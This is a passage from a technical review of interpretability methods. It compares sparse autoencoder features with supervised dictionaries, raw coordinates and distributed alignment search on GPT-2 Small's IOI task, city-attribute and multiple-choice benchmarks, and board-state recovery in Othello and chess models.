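The dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. To get the vector for "John" at some location in the model, such as the output of one head, the researchers average the activation $a(p)$ over all prompts $p$ whose answer is John and subtract the average over all prompts:

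$$u_{\text{IO=John}} = \mathbb{E}\big[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{John}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[a(p)\big].$$

They call the result a mean feature dictionary. The three attributes vary independently in their dataset, so the effects of different subjects and orders cancel out across the John prompts, leaving what "John" adds. The dictionary then approximates any activation as

$$\hat{a}(p) = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}},$$

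using the vectors for that prompt's three values. This is the same form as an SAE reconstruction with three active features, but less flexible, because each vector always has the same strength. That suits this task, where a name is either the answer or not.

To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtract one vector and add another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO=John}} + u_{\text{IO=Mary}} .$$

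Suppose a head's output had only two coordinates, with an overall average of $(1, 1)$, an average of $(3, 1)$ on John prompts and an average of $(1, 4)$ on Mary prompts. The vector for John is then $(2, 0)$ and the vector for Mary is $(0, 3)$. If the output on the example prompt is $(3.2, 0.9)$, the edited output is

$$(3.2,\ 0.9) - (2,\ 0) + (0,\ 3) = (1.2,\ 3.9).$$

The edited output still differs from the Mary average by $(0.2, -0.1)$, just as the original differed from the John average. That difference comes from the subject, the order and everything else about the prompt, which the edit should not change. If the vectors are right, the model should now end the sentence with "Mary".

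Makelov and colleagues used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the published circuit. A head compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, which determines how much it attends to each one, and then copies information from the values of the tokens it attends to.

### Sufficiency and necessity of the reconstructions

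One test checks whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the model needs for the task. Write $L(v)$ for the average logit difference when the activations at some location are replaced by $v$, and $L(a)$ for the unmodified model. The sufficiency score compares the model running on reconstructions with the unmodified model:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{L(\hat{a})}{L(a)} .$$

For necessity, the researchers remove the reconstruction and keep the error term, on top of the average activation $\bar{a}$. If the error term contains nothing useful, this should do as much damage as mean ablation:

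$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\big|L(\bar{a} + a - \hat{a}) - L(\bar{a})\big|}{\big|L(a) - L(\bar{a})\big|} .$$

GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on these prompts is about 3.3. If mean ablation lowered it to 0.3, and the mean activation plus the error term gave 0.9, the necessity score would be $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$, meaning the dictionary did not capture a fifth of the location's contribution.

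The sufficiency score is more lenient than the faithfulness ratio because it doesn't subtract a baseline for the ablated model. At a location where mean ablation still leaves a logit difference of 1.65, a dictionary that always returned the average activation would have a sufficiency score of 0.5.

The researchers replaced activations in whole groups of heads that share a role, such as all the name movers and their backups, to get a stronger effect. The supervised dictionary did well on both scores. SAEs trained on IOI prompts came next, and those trained on general web text did clearly worse. The paper's 2024 version calls the IOI-trained SAEs significantly worse than the supervised dictionary but "not catastrophically bad", while the 2025 version simply calls them good.

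### Editing with a limited number of features

The second test measures control, which is how well a researcher can change one attribute by exchanging a few features. This test is needed because good reconstructions don't show that a dictionary separates one attribute from another.

An SAE may have no single feature for "the answer is John". It could represent the name with several features, each active in different contexts. To avoid assuming a one-to-one match, Makelov and colleagues let the edit use any features that help. They run the model on the original prompt $p_s$ and on a target prompt $p_t$ that differs only in the attribute they want to change. They then look for a set $R$ of features to remove from the original activation, and a set $A$ of features to add from the target's reconstruction, that bring the result as close as possible to the target activation:

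$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert a(p_s) - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a(p_t) \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $d_i$ is a feature's direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its activations on the original and target prompts. Checking every combination would take too long, so a greedy search selects the features. With $k = 2$, the edit can remove one feature and add one, like the supervised edit.

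Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the model predicts the same next token after the edit as when researchers insert the whole target activation.

Accuracy and a small $k$ are not enough, because an SAE could pass without separating the attributes at all. Suppose it had one feature for every combination of IO name, S name and order, about 93,000 in this dataset. Exactly one feature would be active on each prompt, and exchanging it for another would change any attribute perfectly. But the exchange would replace the entire activation, including the attributes that were supposed to stay the same. The researchers therefore also measure the size of each edit, by giving every active feature a weight:

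$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat{a} - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2} .$$

The weights of all active features add up to 1. If three features at right angles contribute vectors of length 3, 2 and 1, their weights are $\tfrac{9}{14}$, $\tfrac{4}{14}$ and $\tfrac{1}{14}$, so removing the largest removes 64% of the reconstruction. In the SAE with one feature per combination, every edit would remove a weight of 1. The supervised edit is again the reference, because an attribute with a large vector needs a large edit.

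This search gives SAEs an advantage because it uses the target activation and can select different features for every prompt, whereas the supervised edit has to use the same vectors for John and Mary every time. The researchers also ran a stricter version, choosing features by how well their activity matched the labels "John" and "Mary".

### Matching features to labels

The measure of that match is the F1 score, which also serves as the third test, interpretability. Let $F$ be the set of prompts on which a feature is active and $A$ the set with some property, such as having Mary as the answer. Then

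$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

If Mary is the answer to 100 prompts, and a feature is active on 90 of those and 30 others, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.82. Most of the evaluations require an F1 score of at least 0.8. A high threshold matters for common properties because a feature can score fairly high without distinguishing prompts that have the property from those that don't. If half the prompts have the IO name first, a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67 for that property.

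The supervised features score 1 by construction. For SAE features, the researchers searched a list of candidate descriptions, including single names, a name in a given position, the gender usually associated with a name, and groups of names. Many features scored above 0.8, and their descriptions fitted the known roles of the heads. For example, name mover outputs had features for particular IO names, and induction heads had features for the order of the names.

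SAEs trained on general text also had many high-scoring features, which resembled those of the task-trained SAEs. But the general-text SAEs did badly in the editing test. Features can therefore be easy to describe without being useful for changing what the model does.

### Why the two versions disagree

In the 2024 version, edits using baseline SAEs trained on the task could change the order and, to a small extent, the IO name, but they required changing more features than edits using the supervised dictionary. The most successful SAE edits were also larger than the supervised ones, though they didn't completely overwrite the activation. With SAEs trained on general text, it often took changes to 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect, and sometimes 32 were not enough.

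The researchers soon decided that they had been unfair to SAEs. In June 2024, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), a post, reported much better results. A workshop paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), extended them. The ICLR version includes the improvements.

| | May 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
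|---|---|---|
| Designs trained on the task | Baseline | Baseline, gated and TopK |
| How the researchers chose SAEs for editing | By sparsity and how much task performance the reconstructions preserved | By how close their edits came to the target activations; for TopK, by fixing three active features |
| Result with two changed features | Clearly worse than the supervised dictionary | Gated and especially TopK SAEs competitive with it |
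| General-text SAEs on IOI | Often 32 or more changed features | Still worse than task-trained ones |

The training procedure also changed to restart unused features at two points, vary the learning rate and save more intermediate versions to choose from. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown. But the SAE's design must account for part of the improvement, because baseline SAEs trained with the new procedure were still markedly worse than the supervised dictionary.

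One possible reason is that gated and TopK SAEs largely avoid shrinkage, which makes feature activations too small. If a feature for "John" has only half the activation it should, subtracting it removes only half of the model's representation of "John".

Choosing SAEs by sparsity was reasonable in itself. In the June post, SAEs with fewer active features tended to give better edits, and sparsity predicted their success better than did the share of the logit difference that the reconstructions preserved. This is a reason for caution about using reconstruction quality to choose a dictionary for circuit work.

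The later result omits edits of the S name, one of the three attributes. For those edits, the unedited model agreed with the full replacement almost as often as the supervised edit did, which makes the comparison too noisy. But in the 2024 version, the queries of the name mover heads were an exception. The test could distinguish the methods there, and the SAE features failed. "Competitive with supervised features" therefore applies only to the IO name and the order.

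### The frozen-decoder control

A flexible search over many features might find an edit that works even if the features are meaningless. To test this, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs whose decoder directions were frozen at random initial values. The rest of each SAE learned to approximate activations as sparse sums of these random directions.

On the same editing test, these SAEs did much worse than ordinary task-trained SAEs in both versions of the paper, so the directions that training finds contain information about the task.

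In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on general text gave only about as much control over the IOI task as the frozen-decoder SAEs, whose directions are random. The comparison isn't quite even, because the frozen-decoder SAEs could still learn from IOI prompts when each direction should be active, while the general SAEs had to cover all web text.

### Task-trained and general dictionaries

The best results come from SAEs trained only on IOI prompts. Researchers who build feature circuits normally use general dictionaries, as Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues did, because they want one dictionary that works for any behaviour. Training an SAE on one task also requires knowing the task in advance, which removes much of the appeal of an unsupervised method.

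The failure of the general-text SAEs on IOI is not conclusive either, because higher-quality ones might have done better. They all used the baseline design, and the researchers trained fewer of them because each one took more compute to train. Between 20% and 90% of their features were dead, meaning they almost never activated.

The ICLR version includes a small test of that possibility with TopK SAEs. It uses a four-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Each prompt describes a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and ends with "So [name] really loved both". The model should favour the right animal over other animals, and the right sport over other sports.

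The supervised dictionary worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about a different animal made the new animal rank first in 77.1% of cases. A supervised edit did so in 73%, and accuracy on the sport stayed at 82.8%. Changing two, four, six or eight features in TopK SAEs trained on the same stories as the model did not reproduce the full effect.

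Part of the difference may come from how many features are active at once. The TopK SAEs for IOI had three active features per activation, so swapping one replaced a third of them. The SAEs for the stories had 32 or 64, so editing eight changes only a small part of the representation. This limit is still a disadvantage for anyone who hopes to find one feature per concept.

Baseline SAEs trained on task data did succeed on the greater-than task. In 90% of cases, exchanging as few as two features in each of seven heads gave the same prediction as replacing the heads' outputs, compared with 38% without edits. This suggests that the narrowness of the training data matters more than anything specific to IOI.

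Later experiments on larger models also found general dictionaries at a disadvantage, at least when researchers use them naively. Wu et al., in *AxBench*, compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and found SAEs uncompetitive at both. One of the best detectors was difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. This gives the same direction as a mean feature vector. If a share $q$ of the texts contains the concept, then

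$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[a] = (1 - q)\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{no concept}]\big).$$

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace much of the problem to how researchers choose features. Features that respond to a clear pattern in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved by a factor of two to three and became competitive with supervised methods. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, treats an SAE as a set of unlabeled linear probes (simple detectors that read a property from the activations). On that view, a dictionary that contains a useful direction can still perform badly until someone identifies that direction.

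### Feature occlusion

Makelov and colleagues also found two ways in which SAEs differ from the supervised dictionary even after careful training. The first is feature occlusion, in which an SAE learns one attribute and largely misses another that matters just as much, because the learned attribute has slightly larger vectors.

They found the effect in the queries of one name mover, head 0 in layer 10 (L10H0). The query determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. With the supervised dictionary, the researchers could split the head's attention score for a token into 16 dot products, one for each pairing of the four parts of the query (its average and three attributes) with the four parts of the key. Most were close to zero, but in one of the exceptions, the IO name in the query unexpectedly reduced the head's attention to that name. The name in the query comes from name movers in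 the previous layer, which have already identified it as the answer. The head therefore seems to tell the two names apart by their order.

Ablating either name attribute in this query changes the logit difference by about 0.5, but the SAEs mostly learned features for IO names. The researchers trained SAEs on 100,000 prompts with many combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty, then counted how many names had a feature with an F1 score of at least 0.5. The table gives the results for the most successful penalty.

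| Features in the SAE | IO names with a matching feature | S names with a matching feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

Lack of space can't explain the gap, since the supervised dictionary needs only about 500 features. The researchers suspected vector length, because the IO vectors are slightly longer on average than the S vectors. To test this, they subtracted a growing fraction $\alpha$ of the IO vector from each activation before training:

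$$a_\alpha(p) = a(p) - \alpha\, u_{\text{IO}} .$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs learned fewer IO features and more S features. Because the S information did not change, this is strong evidence that vector length affects which features SAEs learn. Synthetic data made of random vectors with the same average lengths produced a similar effect, but that effect disappeared when the researchers accepted lower F1 scores.

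A simplified calculation shows why a small difference in length can have a large effect. Suppose an SAE can spend one feature on a vector of length $c$. Without the feature, the loss from that vector is $c^2$. With it, the loss is $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = c - \lambda/2$. The feature therefore reduces the loss by

$$c^2 - \Big(\lambda c - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\Big) = \Big(c - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

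With $\lambda = 2$, learning a vector of length 3 reduces the training loss by 4, while learning one of length 2 reduces it by only 1. Learning a vector of length 1 or less doesn't reduce the loss at all, however much the model depends on that vector. The training objective rewards a feature for the size of what it reconstructs, regardless of its effect on the output.

Occlusion matters for circuits because the method can select only features that are in the dictionary. A feature circuit that includes this head might show the IO name but leave out the S name, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission. Some of the missing information could end up in the error term, which is another reason to also report results without error terms.

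### Over-splitting

The order of the names has only two values, so the supervised dictionary represents it with two vectors. In the L10H0 queries, task-trained SAEs divided it among ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in how the SAEs had divided the prompts.

SAEs that started from different random values or were trained on different prompts learned order features that were more similar than chance would predict, so random quirks of training are not the whole explanation.

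Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. Each data point belongs to one of two noisy clusters in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. The ideal SAE for a human reader would have two features, one per cluster. But a largely random SAE with 1,000 features achieved a lower total loss at every sparsity penalty they tried. The SAEs they trained on these data also learned many features.

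The likely reason is the size of the noise, which has an average squared length of 100, while the vector that separates the clusters has a squared length of 4. Nearly all the reconstruction error therefore comes from noise, and an SAE with spare features can lower its loss by fitting some of that noise. More data would not help, because the objective itself rewards this.

The researchers point out that over-splitting doesn't prove the SAE has failed, because the sparsest description of the activations may not include a two-valued attribute. But someone reading the circuit then has ten units with no description of their own instead of one they can understand.

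### Who chooses the attributes

The comparison depends on attributes that people chose, so an SAE could score lower because it represents the task in a different but equally valid way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this risk in the 2024 version.

The researchers have a reasonable defence. The attributes come from earlier research on the circuit, and the supervised dictionary had to pass the same tests before serving as a reference. Its edits agreed with full replacement in more than 80% of cases. A dictionary based on another sensible-looking set of labels, the first, second and third names in each prompt, approximated the model poorly. A more detailed dictionary, with a separate vector for each name in each position, essentially reproduced the original one.

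The defence is weaker for interpretability than for editing. The editing search doesn't depend on what features mean, but a feature can get a high F1 score only if it matches a description on the researchers' list. One feature's best description, with an F1 score of 0.86, was a group of 23 names that included Elijah, Emily and Ethan but also Keith and Dave. On ordinary web text, a similar feature became active before words beginning with "E" in general. That feature is most naturally described in terms of spelling, which is not one of the three attributes.

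The researchers also used knowledge of the task to choose the SAEs. They picked gated SAEs by how close each one's edits came to the target activations, and set TopK SAEs to three active features because the supervised dictionary has three. The SAEs learned their directions without labels, but the researchers used the labels to decide which SAEs to test. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour could not choose SAEs this way.

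### Small edits and small circuits

$k$ counts the features changed for one prompt in one location, so success with $k = 2$ does not show that the circuit is very small. The researchers edit a whole group of heads at once. There are 11 name movers and backup name movers, so an edit with $k = 2$ can change 22 features. The total across a dataset is larger. If ten features represent one order of names, each prompt may need only one of them, while a circuit for the whole task needs all ten. Over-splitting can therefore make a circuit much larger without affecting the editing score.

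The supervised dictionary isn't small in this sense either, because it has a separate vector for every name in every location, whereas a single name mover head can copy any name.

The study also doesn't show how neurons would have performed. It covers only attention heads, whose queries and outputs each have 64 coordinates and no nonlinearity of their own, so those coordinates would have been a weak baseline, much like the MLP output coordinates in the agreement experiments. The frozen decoder is the closest it comes to a comparison with untrained units. Testing features against a strong neuron baseline would require making the same kind of edit in an MLP block, either by exchanging a few features or by changing a few hidden neurons, and comparing the results.

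## Locating named variables: neurons, dictionary features and trained directions

The IOI comparison did not include neurons. Other tests compare the coordinates of the raw activation with SAE features and trained directions. A researcher names a variable in advance, such as the country a city is in, and checks which units encode it. In the largest such comparison, SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates, and directions trained to find the variable usually did best.

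### Swapping one variable between two prompts

The basic tool is the interchange intervention, which copies the values of the units said to hold a variable from one prompt into another. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) explains it with two multiple-choice questions. Prompt A states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the model answers "C". Prompt B asks a different question with options labelled K, B, Q and D, and the correct answer is the fourth option, "D".

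To test whether certain units hold the position of the correct option, researchers run the model on prompt A but give those units the values they have on prompt B. If the units hold the position and nothing else, the model should choose the fourth option of the coconut question, which is labelled "A". If it still answers "C", the units don't control the position. If it answers "D", they carry the letter itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

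The same formula covers every kind of unit. Let $F$ rewrite an activation $h$ in terms of the chosen units, and let $s$ be a list with a 1 for each unit to copy and a 0 for each unit to leave alone. Then

$$h_{\text{new}} = F^{-1}\big((1-s)\odot F(h_A) + s\odot F(h_B)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If $F(h_A) = (2, 0, 5)$, $F(h_B) = (7, 1, 4)$ and $s = (1, 0, 0)$, the new values are $(7, 0, 5)$.

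For raw coordinates, $F$ leaves the activation unchanged. For SAE features, $F$ is the encoder, and the decoder takes the place of $F^{-1}$. In both cases, researchers must find the list $s$, also called a mask. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) describes the usual method, differential binary masking. Each entry starts as a fraction, $s_i = \sigma(m_i/T)$, and training adjusts $m_i$ until the intervention produces the predicted answers. Lowering the temperature $T$ during training pushes each entry towards 0 or 1. With $m_i = 0.5$, for example, $s_i$ is 0.62 at $T = 1$ and 0.99 at $T = 0.1$.

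Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $F$, a rotation of the activation, so that some of the new axes hold the variable. DAS adjusts its directions until the intervention works, whereas the supervised dictionary for IOI averaged activations with the same label.

### The benchmark's causal-variable track

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, included a track for this kind of test. (The other track, on which Arora and colleagues tried RelP, scores circuits.) The variables come from five tasks:

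- In simple multiple-choice questions, the variables are the position of the correct option and the letter the model should give.
- ARC has the same two variables, but its school science questions require knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply.
- In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units digits produce a carry.
- RAVEL asks for the country, continent or language of a city. Changing one of these should leave the others alone.
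- IOI has one variable for the repeated name and one for its position, and uses a different score.

The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma-2-2B and then Llama 3.1 8B, the two models with SAE results. Each figure is an average over layers, using the best token position in each layer. Muratore and Mathis added the first column, which shows the accuracy from copying a random subspace with as many dimensions as DAS uses.

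| Variable | Random subspace | Coordinates | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: letter | 19 / 16 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 95 / 94 |
| Multiple choice: position | 33 / 33 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 77 / 77 |
| ARC (easy): letter | 18 / 17 | 82 / 85 | 70 / 74 | 88 / 88 |
| ARC (easy): position | 33 / 33 | 63 / 69 | 54 / 55 | 76 / 74 |
| Addition: carry | 26 / 26 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 31 / 54 |
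| City: continent | 61 / 62 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 75 / 75 |
| City: country | 50 / 51 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 57 / 58 |
| City: language | 55 / 56 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 62 / 63 |

SAE features score 1 to 14 points below coordinates in all 16 comparisons, which supports the reported finding. If only each method's best layer is compared, SAEs score one point higher in three of the 16. That difference is too small to matter, since Muratore and Mathis saw scores for their own method vary by about a point when they repeated the training at one site. The addition row is the least certain because versions of the benchmark paper give different figures for it. The figures here are the ones Muratore and Mathis could reproduce.

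The city rows should be read against the random column, because in half of the test pairs the attribute being tested should stay the same, and an intervention that does nothing gets all of those right. Compared with this baseline, SAE features score two or three points higher on continent and one or two points lower on country and language. Coordinates do only slightly better. On these attributes, "no better than neurons" mostly means that neither kind of unit separated the variables.

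The SAEs' results probably can't be blamed on how their features were chosen. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that features that vary with a behaviour need not affect it. Gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect of ablating a single feature in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe fitted to the activations did so in only 17–35%. But the benchmark's masks don't rely on such correlations, because they are trained on the results of interventions.

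### Entries since the first release

The most recent official entries described in print come from the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition, where one team entered the causal-variable track with two methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Both methods extend DAS with nonlinear functions, and neither uses a dictionary. On Llama 3.1, the simpler one raised the average score for the country variable from 58% to 70%. The organisers warn that a flexible nonlinear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and ask for more controls.

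In November 2026, Muratore and Mathis still used the original SAE scores as their dictionary baseline. Those scores come from the SAEs that Mueller and colleagues tested, and a newer dictionary might do better.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 Small

Chaudhary and Geiger reached a similar result in 2024 with a smaller model and older SAEs. They used the city test that Huang and colleagues introduced in *RAVEL* (2024), where a version of DAS also did best. If the units for "country" are right, copying their values from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Toronto should make GPT-2 Small place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

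The model is weak at geography, so each prompt began with five solved examples. The researchers kept 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent the model identified correctly. They tested four public SAEs: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research that were also trained to preserve the model's output. The table shows the results of trying to change only the country. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers about the new country, then about the unchanged continent.

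| Units | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 96, 46 | 97, 49 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95, 51 | 88, 53 |
| Bloom SAE | 49, 36 | 79, 48 |
| Apollo SAE, output loss only | 84, 24 | 66, 22 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later-layer losses | 86, 33 | 66, 22 |
| DAS | 94, 93 | 98, 91 |

Chaudhary and Geiger average the two numbers and conclude that only the OpenAI SAE matched the coordinates. Both look weaker when the numbers are considered separately. Copying the entire activation would also change the country, and the continent would stay correct whenever the two cities shared one. The coordinate mask nearly did this, copying 89% of the coordinates at layer 1. To change the continent instead, it copied only 12%. The model then kept the right country 97% of the time but gave the new continent only 48% of the time, which is roughly what copying nothing would achieve if about half the pairs share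 a continent. So the coordinate baseline, which the SAEs struggled to match, probably did little to separate country from continent.

Poor reconstruction partly explains why the SAEs did badly. Passing the layer 1 activation through the Bloom SAE without a swap preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, while the OpenAI SAE preserved 95%. Reconstruction with the second Apollo SAE removed almost all of this knowledge at layer 1, yet swaps through the same SAE produced the right new country 86% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

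### Later SAEs on city attributes

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, made this a routine measurement. It averages a cause score, for changing the intended attribute, and an isolation score, for leaving the others unchanged. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.698 on cause and 0.736 on isolation. The models and attributes differ from those in the GPT-2 study, so the averages aren't comparable. The similar scores are still encouraging, because an SAE that copied nearly everything or nearly nothing would do well on one and badly on the other.

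It is less clear that these results depend on the learned features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), fully trained SAEs of one design scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with important parts frozen at random values did about as well. By contrast, Makelov and colleagues had found that SAEs with random directions did much worse than trained ones on IOI. One likely reason for the difference is that Makelov's edits could change only a few features, while a trained mask can combine many, which makes random directions much less of a handicap.

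The city score also seems insensitive to some known faults of dictionaries. The training method in *C²R* (2026) makes dictionaries split one concept into several features less often, but the score stays about the same, probably because a mask can select all of those features.

### Isolating a variable with many units

These tests can show whether a set of units controls one variable without disturbing others. This matters for circuits because a node that carries both country and continent is hard to label. But the accuracy score doesn't depend on how many units the intervention copies. In the GPT-2 study, the OpenAI SAE's mask for changing the country copied about 70% of the features active at layer 1, and even DAS copied 76% of its rotated axes.

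This helps explain why the results look so different from those on subject-verb agreement, where residual-stream and MLP-output coordinates gave far larger circuits than SAE features did. Residual-stream coordinates score higher than SAE features at locating named variables, but a mask may use thousands of coordinates without penalty. Both results can be true of the same model, since a variable may be easy to isolate with many coordinates but impossible with a few.

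The tests also don't build a circuit. Each intervention acts at one layer and one token position, so it can't show how the model computed the variable, which later units read it, or how many units the whole computation needs. The benchmark, whose "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, doesn't test the hidden MLP neurons that did well for Arora and colleagues. Testing those would require a different design, because a variable in the residual stream may be the sum of contributions from neurons in many earlier layers.

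### What training on labels buys

Defenders of SAEs can reply that DAS has an unfair advantage. DAS learns new directions for each variable from examples of the right answer, whereas an SAE learns one dictionary for everything the model does, before anyone has chosen which variables to test. DAS also does little to help a researcher who doesn't yet know which variables to look for.

This is a good explanation for the gap between SAEs and DAS, but not for why SAEs did worse than coordinates. Both used masks trained on the same labels, and the coordinates required no training beyond the model's own. The success of DAS also shows that GPT-2 Small has directions that separate country from continent. As Chaudhary and Geiger point out, an SAE whose features spanned those directions could have matched DAS.

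Muratore and Mathis train a subspace much as DAS does, but take the targets from the model's own answers. On the position variable, at one site in Gemma-2-2B and with equal training, their method scored 90.2%, against 91.7% for DAS. When they also stopped using correct answers to filter the training prompts, it scored 89.3%. They still had to list the possible answers and say how a swap should change the answer. Knowing the correct answers therefore seems to matter less than knowing which variable to look for. On the city attributes, where the model's own answers were often uncertain, their method did worse than DAS throughout.

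DAS may also set too high a reference for comparison. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that copying a trained direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation that contains it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying everything raises the log odds of the new answer by 2 and copying one direction raises them by 5, copying the rest must lower them by about 3. The usual DAS objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared.

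This excess sometimes appears in accuracy too, although accuracy doesn't show its full size. In their experiments inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 combinations of task, layer and sentence region, and its accuracy was also significantly higher at 8,800 of these. For the letter variable in Gemma-2-2B, DAS averages 95% on the benchmark and copying the whole activation averages 61%. Some of that difference may come from removing information that conflicts with the new letter, and some from the training objective. The gap between SAE features and DAS may therefore overstate how much of the model's own computation the SAEs missed.

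## Chess and Othello models, where the board state is known

The tests on cities and multiple-choice questions each looked for a few variables that researchers had chosen in advance. In models trained on board games, researchers can list hundreds. These models receive only lists of moves, but predicting legal moves requires information about where the pieces are. A short program can work out the position after every move. Researchers have used these known positions to grade SAEs, and have also found many neurons in an Othello model that follow simple rules.

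### Recovering the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and others trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 20 million randomly generated legal games. More than 99% of its predicted moves are legal. Adam Karvonen trained a chess model of the same design on 16 million human games, with similar success.

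Linear probes can recover the board state from both models' activations. In OthelloGPT, probes that classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's are more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards. Probes that classify discs as black or white are much less accurate.

OthelloGPT also uses the board state that linear probes find in its residual stream. When researchers edit the residual stream along the probes' directions, the model predicts moves that are legal on the edited board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested for a second copy of the board state by removing the probes' directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and training new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three classes. So an SAE for this layer that misses the board state can't have found an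 equivalent linear representation elsewhere in the same activations.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after layer 6. They listed yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, from 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares. Othello has 128, because each square can hold a disc of either player.

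Their first measure, coverage, takes the single best feature for each property. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the F1 score of the best feature, averaged over the set $G$ of properties:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g) .$$

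The second measure, board reconstruction, lets features work together. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property is present whenever at least one of its high-precision features is on. If $\hat{b}_t(x)$ is the board predicted in this way and $b(x)$ is the true one, then

$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t}\, F_1\big(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x)\big),$$

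where $D$ is the set of test positions. The table gives the best scores for the positions of the pieces.

| Game and measure | Linear probe | SAE on the trained model | SAE on a model with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

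The SAEs did far better on the trained models than on models with random weights, so their scores depend on what the models learned. They still did worse than the probes, which learned from labels, as the supervised dictionary for IOI did.

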